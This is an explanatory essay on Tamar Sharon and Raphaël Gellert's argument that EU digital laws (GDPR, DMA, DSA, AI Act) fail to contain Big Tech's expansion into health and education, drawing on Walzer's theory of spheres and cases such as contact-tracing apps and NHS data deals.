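# Tamar Sharon and Raphaël Gellert on why EU digital law does not contain Big Tech's move into public sectors

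## The paper and the theory of justice behind it

In *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), the philosopher Tamar Sharon and the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert argue that the European Union's digital laws do not contain Big Tech expansionism, the move of large technology firms into sectors outside their traditional business, such as health care and education. Those laws protect personal data, civil and political rights, and fair markets. Sharon and Gellert hold that a firm can respect all of these and still do harm, because it can gain influence over how hospitals or schools work without having a good claim to that influence.

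The paper appeared online on 17 August 2023 in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. Sharon is professor of philosophy, digitalization and society at Radboud University in Nijmegen and sits on the European Commission's advisory group on ethics in science and new technologies. Gellert is an assistant professor in ICT and private law at the same university. Their paper belongs to a special issue of eight articles and one commentary. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) wrote the issue's editorial, *Sphere transgressions*. Nearly all the contributors had attended workshops at Radboud in 2022, so the issue is better read as developing a shared idea than as testing it independently.

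Four EU laws matter most for the argument:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, limits what organisations may do with personal data and gives people rights over it.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) aims at fair competition, and places special duties on gatekeepers, the very large platform companies that the EU designates under it.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms deal with illegal content, and makes the largest of them assess the risks that they create for society.
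- The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, bans a few and sets requirements for the risky ones.

Of these, only the AI Act was still a proposal in August 2023. The DMA and the DSA had become law the year before, but there was little practice to judge them by. Wicker (2024) reports in *Levelling with the tech giants* that the EU did not name the first 22 gatekeeper services until September 2023.

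IViR's *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023), the notice for a lecture by Sharon at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, summarises the complaint against these laws. EU strategy focuses on data protection, but firms can expand without touching data. It focuses on political and civil rights, but socio-economic rights (rights to goods such as health care and education) may be in more danger. It also focuses on fair markets, but health and education are not markets in need of fairer competition. This description of the EU's aims is not very controversial. Codagnone and Weigl think the EU makes too many digital laws, but their *Leading the Charge on Digital Regulation* (2023) also describes the aims of those laws as fundamental rights, democratic values and competitive markets. The disputed claim is that something of value lies outside those aims, and Sharon and Gellert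 rely on a theory of justice from 1983 to support it.

### Walzer's spheres

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer set out the theory in *Spheres of Justice*. He starts from the goods that a society distributes, such as money, medical care, school places, public office and honours. These goods have social meanings, in the sense that what they are depends partly on what a community takes them to be for. His central claim is that the meaning of a good also determines how people should distribute it. Medical care is for the sick, so it should go to those who need it. Commodities change hands by free exchange. Public office should go to the best qualified. Political power belongs to equal citizens, though the persuasive will end up with more of it. A sphere is an area of social life with its own goods and rule for distributing them fairly.

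On this view inequality is not unjust in itself. Some people get more medical care than others because they are sicker, and some get richer because others want what they sell. Walzer rejects "simple equality", in which everyone holds the same amount of everything, and argues for "complex equality", in which people may be unequal within each sphere, provided that their standing in one gives them no advantage in another. In the formal version, given in the encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)*, nobody should receive a good x merely because they have another good y, without regard to what x means.

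Suppose a woman runs a bakery. Her bread is better than the bread across the street, so she earns more than the man who bakes it and buys a larger house. Walzer has no objection. Then both bakers need a new hip, and she pays the hospital to operate on her first, although he is in worse pain. Walzer objects to this even though she earned the money honestly, because medical care should go by need, and her customers' choices have no bearing on whose hip is worse. If the money also gets her son into a better school and herself onto the town council, the other baker is at a disadvantage in medical care, education and politics because his bread sold less well.

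Money in this example is a dominant good, one whose owners can use it to command goods in other spheres. A sphere transgression occurs when someone converts a fairly won advantage in one sphere into an advantage in another, where it gives them no claim. Walzer calls it tyranny when a person or group rules outside their own sphere, an idea he took from the seventeenth-century philosopher Pascal. Because the trouble lies in what a good can obtain, he thinks society should block certain exchanges, such as the sale of votes, and need not even out everyone's holdings. He therefore objects less to monopoly than to dominance. His theory differs in this from rules for fair markets, which deal mainly with a firm's power inside markets and less with what that power can obtain outside them.

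Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher, reviewed Walzer's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and objected that political arguments almost never start from a shared understanding of how to distribute a good. In American medicine, Walzer took public programmes for the old and the poor as evidence that Americans treat care as a matter of need. Dworkin replied that the poor get much worse care than the middle classes can buy, and that this is surely also evidence of how Americans view care. He also accused Walzer of treating spheres as fixed packages, so that a society which publicly funds some medicine has committed itself to equal care for all. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, likewise judged the notion of autonomous spheres "too weak to support the weight of much theorizing".

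Both objections are serious for Walzer's general theory. They weaken Sharon and Gellert's use of it less, because most European countries run or fund health care and schooling on the principle that everyone should have them. The shared understanding that Dworkin could not find in the United States is therefore easier to identify in Europe, though it is still far from complete. Europeans also argue about private clinics and private schools, and Walzer does not settle how much a public hospital may leave to a contractor.

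### A digital sphere

Walzer named no sphere of digital goods, and Sharon began to add one during the pandemic. Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy?*, examined the software that Apple and Google had built for contact-tracing apps, and described the two firms as turning a legitimate advantage in producing digital goods into illegitimate access to health. According to the 2024 editorial, the main goods of the digital sphere are digital products and expertise. Advantage there is distributed by "a form of merit": firms that worked hard at hardware, software, cloud infrastructure and data analysis became very good at it, and their lead is fair as long as it stays within that sphere.

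Digital expertise (the know-how, software and infrastructure that give technology firms entry to other sectors) becomes a dominant good when those sectors demand it. Hospitals are short of staff, schools are short of teachers, farmers have to shrink their ecological footprint, and in each case policymakers look for a digital solution. Stevens and colleagues stress that the firms do not bring this about alone. Public institutions and the politicians who fund them seek digital help, often believing that the public sector is bad at building its own systems. The editorial therefore calls for scrutinising the buyers as much as the sellers.

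Sharon (2021), in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, argues that we miss how the firms get in if we leave out the digital sphere and see only the power of money that Walzer always feared. She looked at how people justify the presence of technology firms in medicine, and found few appeals to market values. Executives at Apple spoke of democratizing medical data. Verily, the life sciences arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, offered tools for handling more data than clinicians can manage. Sharon grants that public statements do not reveal real motives, but doctors and scientists with nothing to sell gave similar reasons. The protocol of a Parkinson's study that Verily ran with Radboud's own medical centre cites the company's "analytics capabilities" as a help in answering research questions. Sharon concludes that the most dangerous conversion now under way starts from technical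 expertise, and warns of a "new industrial tyranny". The editorial adds that digitalization can change a sphere even when nobody is selling anything, and gives the example of electronic patient records, which reorganised the work of doctors and nurses whether or not any company profited from the data.

Big Tech's case differs from the baker's in a way the editorial does not dwell on. The baker uses money to obtain medical treatment, the good that medicine distributes. A technology firm in the health sector obtains influence over how others provide care, which diseases they study and which tools they use, and those harmed need not be rivals pushed down a queue for treatment. Walzer's book contains a closer case, which Dworkin retells in his review. George Pullman, the American manufacturer of railway cars, built a town around his factory and tried to use his success in the market to govern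 his employees' lives as he ran his machines. The editorial calls Big Tech's new power illegitimate because the firms lack the medical or teaching expertise that should guide decisions in those sectors, and because they are not accountable in the way that public bodies are. Both reasons apply fairly well to Pullman.

The claim about merit is shakier. Stevens and colleagues concede in a note that the firms' success also owes something to unlawful treatment of customers and to buying up competitors, but answer that many people see it as mostly earned. The concession does little harm to the argument. If the firms cheated, there are already grounds to act under competition and data protection law, and the theory is interesting because the firms would be at fault under it even if they had not cheated. It is harder to explain why merit should be the rule at all. Schools and hospitals obtain software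 and cloud storage by contract, much as they obtain desks, so by Walzer's own method digital products would seem to belong in the market sphere, under free exchange. Expertise is a better candidate for a separate good than digital products are, since a hospital that buys a system does not acquire the ability to build one.

Jeroen van den Hoven applied Walzer to information technology in the 1990s, before Sharon did, and Helen Nissenbaum later developed a related view that replaces spheres with "contexts". Both are concerned with the movement of data, as when something a patient tells a doctor reaches an employer, who uses it to decide who gets a job. *FuturICT* (2012), which Van den Hoven co-wrote, describes many privacy violations as morally inappropriate transfers of personal data between "spheres of access". Sharon and her colleagues are concerned instead with the movement of power, so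 the two approaches can disagree about the same case, such as contact tracing. Privacy experts praised the Apple and Google software because it kept data decentralised, which left little wrongful transfer for Van den Hoven or Nissenbaum to object to. Yet some governments had wanted a centralised system, and most of those building apps ended up with the firms' design. Sharon sees this as a transgression into public health and politics, which good privacy engineering made easier.

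### Sphere or layer

An obvious objection is that the digital is not a sphere. Medicine, education and politics have purposes of their own, while software is used in all of them. It may be more accurate to think of the digital as a layer that runs through the whole of society. *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (2022) lends the objection some support from within Walzer's theory. It argues that software makes spheres permeable, since a program can treat a person's standing in one sphere as a criterion for something in another, whether or not that is moral. On that view, it would be odd to count computing as another sphere, because it erodes the boundaries between spheres.

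If the layer view is right, it is harder to argue that technology companies cross a border when they enter medicine. A hospital's record system is part of how the hospital practises medicine, so the people who design it are already inside the sphere, as scanner makers are. Few people would call scanner makers transgressors, although they too have expertise that doctors need and lack.

Stevens and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They say they cannot fully address it in an editorial, and appeal to the "heuristic value" of a separate digital sphere, because it lets them apply Walzer to digitalization and draws attention to neglected risks. Sharon had made the same argument at a panel in November 2022. According to a summary by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study (IAS, 2022), she called spheres an abstract and somewhat heuristic concept, and said that a transgression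 should at least be a "red flag" that prompts deeper investigation.

This reply is reasonable, but a red flag is only a reason to investigate, and the editorial goes further when it calls the firms' advantage in other sectors illegitimate. Supporting that judgment takes more than a heuristic. Someone has to show that the firm has acquired a say it ought not to have in a given school system or hospital, and Sharon's own work leaves open the possibility that it has not. Her 2021 article allows that some transgressions may be beneficial. In an interview with Riemens in *Thinking beyond privacy*, she listed as open questions how to identify a transgression and whether public sectors can work with technology firms without transgression. Ortolani, a contributor to the special issue, notes that legal expertise has also moved into technology firms, for example through Facebook's Oversight Board,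 which raises the possibility that some crossings between sectors do good.

The legal argument depends less on this theory than its vocabulary suggests. Two of the complaints against EU law, that it focuses on data when data is not always at stake and that it neglects socio-economic rights, rest on facts about firms and statutes and do not require a theory of spheres. The complaint about markets does need Walzer's theory or a similar one. A reader who sees health care as one more industry will answer that it needs stronger competition. To resist that answer, Sharon and Gellert must hold that medicine and schooling have distributive rules of their own, but they need not hold that computing does. Linnet Taylor and her colleagues do without a digital sphere in *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?* (2023), the commentary in the special issue. They write of sectors, and attribute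 the firms' advance during the pandemic to looser regulatory controls and to governments' attraction to cheap, efficient infrastructure. The idea of a digital sphere adds a reason to object to a firm that has competed fairly, guarded everyone's privacy and built a good product. Readers who find the idea implausible can still object that the firm has a skill the public body lacks, and that this skill gives it influence over patients or pupils to whom it is not accountable.

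## Three risks that remain when privacy is protected

Sharon and Gellert attribute three risks to this kind of influence: non-equitable returns to the public sector, the reshaping of sectors in line with technology firms' interests, and new dependencies on those firms for basic goods. IViR lists these alongside the familiar privacy risks. Returns are non-equitable when the public sector supplies data, money or labour and firms keep most of the gain. A public service is dependent on a firm when it cannot do without the firm's products or cannot replace them. Reshaping is harder to define, because any useful tool changes how people work. The objection is that the firm's interests or habits determine the change, when doctors, teachers or voters should decide it.

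There is plenty of evidence that the firms are present in these sectors. Sharon's group at Radboud built the Sphere Transgression Watch, an online tool that maps the activities of large American and Chinese technology companies by sector, company and date. The tool does not record harm. An entry may show that a company launched a product for schools, but not whether lessons got worse or whether the schools could drop the product. Riemens reports that the group invites anyone to add information, so growth in the number of entries may partly reflect closer attention.

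Other counts have the same limit. In *EU health data law rolls out the red carpet for Big Tech*, a 2024 article for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Schipper found at least 225 health partnerships that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft entered between 2018 and 2022, mainly in the United States. The four companies' yearly health-related patent applications in the United States rose from 437 in 2013 to 1,456 in 2022, though Schipper notes that some of Apple's increase comes from stock phrases containing the word "health". Evidence of harm must come from individual cases, and the clearest is from the spring of 2020.

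### Apple, Google and the contact-tracing apps

In ordinary contact tracing, health workers ask an infected person whom they have been near and warn those people. Early in the pandemic there were too few tracers, so governments wanted phones to do part of the work. In the design many European governments favoured, each phone sends out random numbers over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stores the numbers it receives from phones nearby. If a user tests positive, the app warns people whose phones were close.

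Designers disagreed about where the matching should happen. In a centralised system, phones send their records to a database run by a health authority, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised system, the records stay on the phones, and each phone checks whether it has been near an infected person's phone. A group of European academics wrote a decentralised protocol called DP-3T. Privacy advocates widely supported the decentralised approach because it kept a government from holding everyone's contacts in one place.

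In April 2020 Apple and Google announced an interface that countries could use to build their own contact-tracing apps. It let iPhones and Android phones exchange signals and worked only with decentralised apps. As Sharon describes it, the interface needed no location data, phones changed their random numbers every 10 to 20 minutes, and infected users had to consent before their phones shared anything. This was close to what privacy researchers had asked for. Marcel Salathé, who helped write DP-3T, called it a "no-brainer", and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, backed it immediately. A few experts dissented, including Jaap-Henk Hoepman, who warned that building tracing into the operating system would leave a dormant capacity for mass surveillance. The interface is still a case of harm without a known privacy breach.

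Germany, Norway and the UK had to redesign centralised apps they had already developed, according to Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025), in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine*. French officials asked the companies for a workaround and, when the companies refused, persisted with a centralised system. A representative of Latvia, which did adopt the interface, compared the talks to running into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Governments could in principle build apps without the interface, but an app that worked badly with the two main phone operating systems, or with neighbouring countries' apps, was less likely to succeed.

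Apple and Google were only part of the reason countries moved towards decentralised apps. Sharon's 2020 article credits the debate over DP-3T with moving several countries, including Germany, in that direction, and the European Parliament also called for decentralised apps. The 2025 paper makes the companies look more decisive than the earlier article does, because it describes them as putting an "abrupt end" to the discussion. France and Latvia are better evidence of the companies' influence than Germany, because officials from both countries complained that the companies would not compromise.

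Epidemiologists lost an overview of the epidemic that a central database might have given them. Bluetooth is a poor guide to infection because some phones pick up signals from 30 metres away but cannot tell the distance, and the signals pass through walls that would stop a virus. With central data, health officials could have followed clusters of infection and filtered out meaningless contacts before sending warnings. People who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Sharon also describes the work of human tracers, who win people's trust and find out whether they have enough food at home to quarantine. No app does this, with or without a central database, so the objection is to automating contact tracing and has little to do with Apple and Google's design.

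Neither paper shows that centralised apps controlled the virus any better, and Kraaijeveld and Sharon say only that the benefit to public health is "questionable". The case shows only that two companies set the terms of a public health measure over the objections of some elected governments. A defender of the companies could answer that any firm may refuse to build what it thinks dangerous, and that many people would applaud Apple for refusing to help a government collect its citizens' contacts. That is a reasonable answer for most firms, because a government can hire another app developer if one refuses. But Apple and Google controlled the operating systems, so their refusal had an effect much like that of a law, and voters had no say in it.

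Reshaping is usually slower than this. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a study of the Dutch contact-tracing app, argue that technology companies value speed and experiment, and often start with a clever solution and then look for a problem it fits. That does little harm in a start-up, but it is poorly suited to public policy, which needs reflection and a wide range of views. Money can also influence a sector's priorities. Alphabet has invested heavily in Parkinson's disease, and its former head Sergey Brin has said openly that this is because a rare form of the disease runs in his family. Kraaijeveld and Sharon worry that such funding draws resources from more pressing needs, although they do not identify a disease that lost out.

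For education, Stevens and colleagues point to the "Google Reference Schools" certificate, which Google gives to schools for outstanding use of its products, and to Google's training programmes for teachers. Their editorial also describes Stevens's interviews with medical researchers who use ResearchKit, Apple's software for running studies on iPhones. The researchers found ways to make do with the software rather than simply welcoming or resisting it. Professionals in these sectors evidently keep some control over how they use a firm's tools.

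### Paying twice

The public pays twice when it funds something and then buys a product that a company has made from it. Kraaijeveld and Sharon explain how this can happen in medicine. Technology firms need medical records to train diagnostic software but do not own any. Public health services have records from care that public money paid for. A firm gets access to these records and uses them to train software, which it owns and sells back to the public sector. The firm would gain in the same way even if the records were perfectly anonymised.

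Their main example comes from the UK. Early in the pandemic the National Health Service (NHS) made agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir and a British start-up called Faculty to build a "data store" that combined information on matters such as hospital beds and ventilators. Marelli, Stevens and colleagues (2023), in *The European health data space*, report that the companies received intellectual property rights and were free to train models on NHS data and profit from them. Kraaijeveld and Sharon write more cautiously that the companies had rights to the models "at least originally". The example is weaker if the NHS later changed the terms. Neither paper reports that the NHS went on to buy any of the models, so the deals show only that a health service in an emergency can accept terms under which it would pay twice.

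The phrase "paying twice" also overstates the loss a little. A hospital has not already paid for the engineering and computing that a company puts into diagnostic software. It pays twice only for what the public's data contributed, and neither paper estimates how much of the price that accounts for. Kraaijeveld and Sharon concede that the products might never have existed without the partnerships, but deny that this makes the terms fair. The closest thing to a measurement comes from research Schipper cites on partnerships between Big Tech and universities or health care providers. In over 99% of the publications studied, the companies alone had filed the resulting patent applications. A hospital might still receive payment under its contract, but it seldom seems to own the invention.

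### The European Health Data Space

The same problem may arise on a much larger scale under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space* (2025). The European Health Data Space (EHDS) will open Europeans' health records to "secondary use", which includes research, policymaking and commercial product development. According to *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a leaflet from the Portuguese health ministry body SPMS, the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, so any judgement about who gains from them is a forecast.

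Marelli and colleagues, a group of 17 experts that includes Sharon, criticised the Commission's original proposal. It required companies to comply with data protection law and to do research that served the general interest, which might have kept out those with bad purposes. The group expected technology firms to meet both requirements easily, since their health projects tend to comply with the law and address real diseases. It asked for provisions to share commercial profits with the people whose data made them possible.

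Two years later, Kraaijeveld and Sharon wrote that the regulation still did not specify how value might flow back to European health care organisations or citizens. They cited the 2023 critique, which dealt with the draft, so the claim needs checking against the law the EU adopted.

The adopted law does provide for payment. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a company that wants individual records applies to a national health data access body for a permit, which lists the fees the company must pay. A permit can run for up to ten years and can be extended once for up to ten more, and the body may charge higher fees for the longer storage. Baussand, Valieri and colleagues (2026), in *D4.1 Guideline for health data access bodies on fees and penalties*, write that the fees should include the cost of handling applications, preparing the data and running the infrastructure, but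 not the cost of originally collecting the data for medical care or anything that public money has already paid for. The guideline is not binding, but it is the most detailed account so far of how the fees should work.

Suppose it costs €40,000 to process a company's application, prepare a set of scans and host them securely. The company pays at most €40,000 and uses the scans to train a product that earns €50 million. The fee would be the same if the product failed. The hospitals that made the scans get no share of the €50 million, and they must pay whatever the company charges if they want the product.

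Kraaijeveld and Sharon are therefore right that the law does not share out the value of what companies make. But they go too far in writing that the public sector carries the labour and costs of the EHDS, because the fees can pass some of the running costs to users. They also suggest charging for access as a way to distribute value more justly, but charges limited to costs will not do that. Schipper quotes the preamble of the 2024 compromise text, which says the resulting products should reach citizens at "affordable and fair prices", and objects that no binding provision backs this up. The rules on privacy are much firmer. Companies must work inside a secure computing environment from which they can download only non-personal data, and people can opt out of secondary use, with some exceptions for public bodies.

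There is a case for fees that only cover costs, because a hospital still has its records after a company has used them, and a higher price could deter universities and small firms. Marelli and colleagues are themselves "in no doubt" that secondary use brings benefits, and mention OpenSAFELY, a British project that supported many studies of health records during the pandemic. Whether the public gets a bad deal from the EHDS will depend largely on what companies charge for the resulting products, which nobody can know yet.

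### Lock-in

Dependency grows because technology firms seldom sell one thing at a time. Kraaijeveld and Sharon describe their health services as parts of a "suite" of devices, apps, cloud storage and operating systems, so a hospital that adopts one part tends to take on the rest. The same can happen to a school that starts using Google Classroom in a lockdown. Its homework and marks build up in the system, it buys laptops that run Google's software, and its teachers take Google's courses. Each step is sensible, but five years later the school can hardly change one part without changing the others, even if Google has never misused a pupil's data. Kraaijeveld and Sharon write that other providers' products "cannot function" in such an ecosystem. That is too strong as a general rule, but leaving can be very expensive even when it is possible. Sharon told Riemens that Classroom may have been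 useful in lockdown, "but we have become too dependent".

*EU legislation on health data a gift to Big Tech*, an early 2024 article by Schipper and two colleagues in Social Europe, reported that Amazon's servers stored an estimated three-quarters of Dutch general practitioners' patient records. The French Health Data Hub, the national platform for sharing health data, relied on Microsoft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the cloud storage market.

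These figures measure concentration, which is not quite the same as dependency. A doctor whose record software stores its files with Amazon may have no dealings with Amazon. To judge dependency, we would need to know how long the software's supplier would take to move the files elsewhere and what the move would cost, and the article gives neither. The Dutch figure is still a reason for concern, because a price rise or a failure at one foreign company could affect most of the country's practices at once, even if each could have moved with enough notice.

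The EHDS is likely to increase demand for cloud services, because health care providers will have to keep records in a standard digital form. Schipper accepts that its rules on compatibility between record systems should make it easier to change supplier, but doubts that they will be enough. *Sovereignty-as-a-service* (2025) describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google have responded to European worries with programmes that promise governments more control over their data and cloud operations. Such a programme may well settle where the data is and who can read it, but still leave a government unable to change supplier.

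### Who invites the firms in

Public officials often approached technology companies first. In March 2020 the White House asked Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to join its pandemic meetings, and British officials invited technology companies to present what they could offer. When Google promised 100,000 Wi-Fi hotspots for remote schooling in California, the state's governor said that "we need more Googles". Sharon attributes much of this to decades of outsourcing and budget cuts, which left governments less able to do the work themselves, and thinks it is truer of the United States and the UK than of continental Europe. *A scoping review of ethical aspects of public-private partnerships in digital health* (2025) notes that public bodies have some bargaining power because the firms need their data and medical knowledge. It adds that the firms are also hiring experts away from public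 organisations, which weakens the public side in the next negotiation.

Sharon grants that the firms' arrival can make a sector more efficient, and that contact-tracing apps could be an important part of a wider pandemic response. Kraaijeveld and Sharon allow that Big Tech's investments may help produce new diagnostic tools and treatments. A fair judgment of the NHS deals would therefore compare them with what the health service could have built or bought elsewhere in March 2020, which may not have been much. The NHS could still have bargained over who would own the models. The governments that objected to Apple and Google's interface had less room to bargain, because the companies would not negotiate over its central feature.

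## How the GDPR, the platform laws and the AI Act measure up

Sharon and Gellert think that EU law misses these risks because its three aims (data protection, civil and political rights, and fair markets) do not match what is at stake in hospitals and schools. On markets, IViR's summary of their paper adds that these sectors need protection from market and "digital" logics. Stevens and colleagues describe technology's logic as efficiency, standardisation and control, which can change a school or hospital regardless of who sells the product.

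According to the summary, the mismatch "may be inherent" to the EU's strategy, in which case stricter enforcement would not remove it. But this criticism is of the strategy as a whole. How far a particular law covers a particular risk depends on the duties it creates, and the criticism fits some laws much better than others.

### The GDPR

Under the GDPR, an organisation that handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a public task. It must collect the data for stated purposes, keep no more than it needs and hold it securely. Health records get extra protection. If its plans are likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess the impact before it starts.

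Stevens and colleagues cite Sharon and Gellert for the view that Big Tech often expands in ways that comply with this law. A focus on compliance may help the firms, as it did when privacy experts welcomed Apple and Google's contact-tracing software. Gellert's 2018 article on risk in the GDPR suggests a reason. He argued that the law is concerned with "compliance risk", meaning that the less an organisation complies, the worse the consequences for people's rights. If he is right, an impact assessment of a fully compliant firm will show little risk, however much influence the firm gains over a hospital.

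The GDPR still gives public bodies some leverage. A cloud company that stores patient records for a hospital normally acts as the hospital's "processor". The company may use the records only on the hospital's instructions, and must return or delete them when the contract ends. The hospital can therefore refuse to let the company train software on the records, or ask for something in exchange. But if the hospital has a legal basis for sharing the data, the GDPR does not stop it from accepting too little in return.

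The GDPR is also of limited help in leaving a supplier, because returned records are of little use until another system can read them. Its right to data portability lets people take their data from one service to another, but the right belongs to individuals and does not cover data that a public body needs for its public tasks. Neither a hospital nor most of its patients could therefore use it to change the hospital's supplier.

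Data protection may soon get weaker. In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* reports that the proposals include exceptions for commercial research and for training AI models, and looser standards for data in which codes replace names. If the EU adopts them, firms will find it easier to use personal data lawfully, and compliance will be even weaker evidence that the public got a fair deal.

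### The Digital Markets Act

de Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, gives the DMA two aims: to let rivals challenge the largest platforms, and to stop those platforms taking a disproportionate advantage of the businesses that use them. The law covers ten kinds of service, including app stores, search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has had more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

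The Commission can depart from these numbers. It did not designate Microsoft's search engine Bing, which met them, because few people depend on it to reach anyone. It did designate Apple's iPadOS, which fell short of them, because its users were locked in. De Streel counts seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them. Gatekeepers must follow 22 rules. For example, they may not rank their own products above a rival's, and they must let users remove pre-installed apps and let other companies' products work with their phones. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the rules.

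De Streel says one aim of the DMA is to spread the value that platforms and their users create more fairly, which sounds close to Sharon and Gellert's concern about non-equitable returns. But the law mainly benefits app developers, advertisers and online sellers. It does not entitle a health service to a share of the profits from software that a firm has trained on the service's records. Riemens reports that Sharon, at a panel on the DMA and the DSA in May 2022, welcomed the EU's aims but complained that neither law treats society as a set of sectors that provide public goods.

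The DMA could do more about dependency, especially in cloud computing, since hospitals and schools rely far more on cloud services than on app stores. The Commission had designated no cloud service when de Streel wrote. In November 2025 it began to investigate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, and on 25 June 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that both should be gatekeeper services. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) overstates the finding in its title but correctly reports that it was preliminary and that both services miss the numerical thresholds. According to TMTPost's Chinese news report *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, the Commission reasoned that customers face lock-in and high switching costs, and that the companies' AI tools have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud.

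A final decision has taken longer than expected. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the decision was in draft. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources expected the designation but that the Commission had still not made it.

If it does, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere and may not impose disproportionate conditions for ending a contract, so a hospital might find it easier to move. From 12 January 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, will also stop cloud providers from charging customers for switching. Rules for fair markets therefore offer public services some benefit, since a hospital that can leave its provider can also bargain for a better price.

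Competition does much less to limit the reshaping of sectors. Suppose the market for classroom software works perfectly, and a school can choose between Google Classroom and three good rivals. All four products might still best suit the teaching that software records most easily, such as short exercises with a right answer. The school would not depend on any single company, but software designers could still have more influence than its teachers over what happens in a lesson. This is the strongest argument for Sharon and Gellert's claim that schools need something other than a fairer market.

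### The Digital Services Act

The DSA requires online platforms to give users a way to report illegal content and complain about the platform's decisions. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, of which de Streel counts 25, have heavier duties. Each year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, civic debate and people's physical and mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. Independent auditors review some of this work, and approved researchers can get data to check it.

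These duties count against the view that EU law protects only individuals. If a platform's design helps false stories spread before an election, it harms the whole electorate, even if nobody has lost any data. The list of risks also includes harm to public health. In 2022 Sharon called for regulation that goes "beyond the needs of individuals", and the DSA partly does so.

The DSA's systemic-risk duties cover only a narrow group of services. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public. Google Classroom shares homework with a class, a hospital's cloud provider is not supposed to share records with anyone, and the contact-tracing interface was part of two operating systems. The duties would probably apply to none of them. They would apply to YouTube if it recommended false cancer cures, which is a serious matter for public health but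 has little to do with who controls a hospital. De Streel also calls the DSA a "managerial solution" because it regulates how companies run their platforms and restricts personalised advertising, the big platforms' main source of income, without banning it.

### The platform laws as utilities regulation

De Streel's chapter contains the best reply to the complaint about markets. Public utilities law traditionally deals with firms whose customers cannot easily go elsewhere, such as railways, power companies and telephone networks, and often requires these firms to serve everyone on fair terms. De Streel concludes that the EU did not design the DMA and the DSA as utilities regulation, but that they have several of its core features and may be an emerging form of it. He sees their overall goal as spreading out the power of Big Tech and governing it better.

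If de Streel is right, the DMA does more than repair markets. A gatekeeper must open its system to rivals even if nobody has shown that it abused its position, much as a railway may have to carry a competitor's freight. In its ruling on TikTok's designation, the EU's General Court held that the Commission could not base its use of the DMA on the methods of competition law, such as defining a market and assessing dominance. Lawmakers who require a firm to open its system recognise that others have come to depend on it, which is one of the things Sharon and Gellert want them to recognise.

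The comparison works less well for the other two risks. Utilities law mainly governs the terms on which a firm supplies its customers. A power company has almost no influence over how doctors treat a stroke, so fair supply is most of what a hospital needs from it. The company that designs the hospital's record system does influence treatment, and would still do so if it served every hospital on equal terms. Utility regulators also often control prices, while the DMA does not cap what a gatekeeper may charge a hospital for cloud storage.

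De Streel himself names another weakness. The DMA and its enforcement have largely overlooked data centres and cloud infrastructure, the parts of Big Tech's business that most resemble a power grid. Designating AWS and Azure under the DMA would make his reading much more convincing.

### The AI Act

The AI Act works mainly like a product safety law, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk uses under strict conditions. Chatbots and AI-generated images are subject to lighter duties, mostly to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face few requirements.

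A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or part of a product, that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, school admissions, exam marking, eligibility for public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) finds that most uses of AI in health care are high-risk.

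The company that makes a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, train it on suitable data, document how it works and make it accurate and secure. The system must keep logs, and people must be able to oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and watch for problems.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses weakens the complaint that EU law neglects socio-economic rights, since it includes school admissions and public benefits. But the Act protects the people an AI system makes decisions about. For example, it benefits pupils by requiring exam software to mark accurately. It does not help a country whose schools can no longer hold exams without one company's software.

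The AI Act's ban on social scoring comes surprisingly close to Walzer. Among other things, it forbids using a score to treat people badly in one social context because of data from an unrelated one. A council could not use a score to deny a family a nursery place because the parents had quarrelled with their neighbours online. This stops a person's reputation in one sphere from following them into another, which is what Van den Hoven worried about. The Act has no similar rule for a company that turns its technical skill into influence over schools.

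Sharon and Gellert counted the AI Act among the laws that do not properly address the three risks, but they were judging a draft. Unlike the Commission's 2021 proposal, the final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Developers must document these models, tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also look for and reduce systemic risks, which include harm to public health and to society as a whole. A failure that halted many hospitals might well count as such a harm, but a steady rise in what hospitals pay for the model would not.

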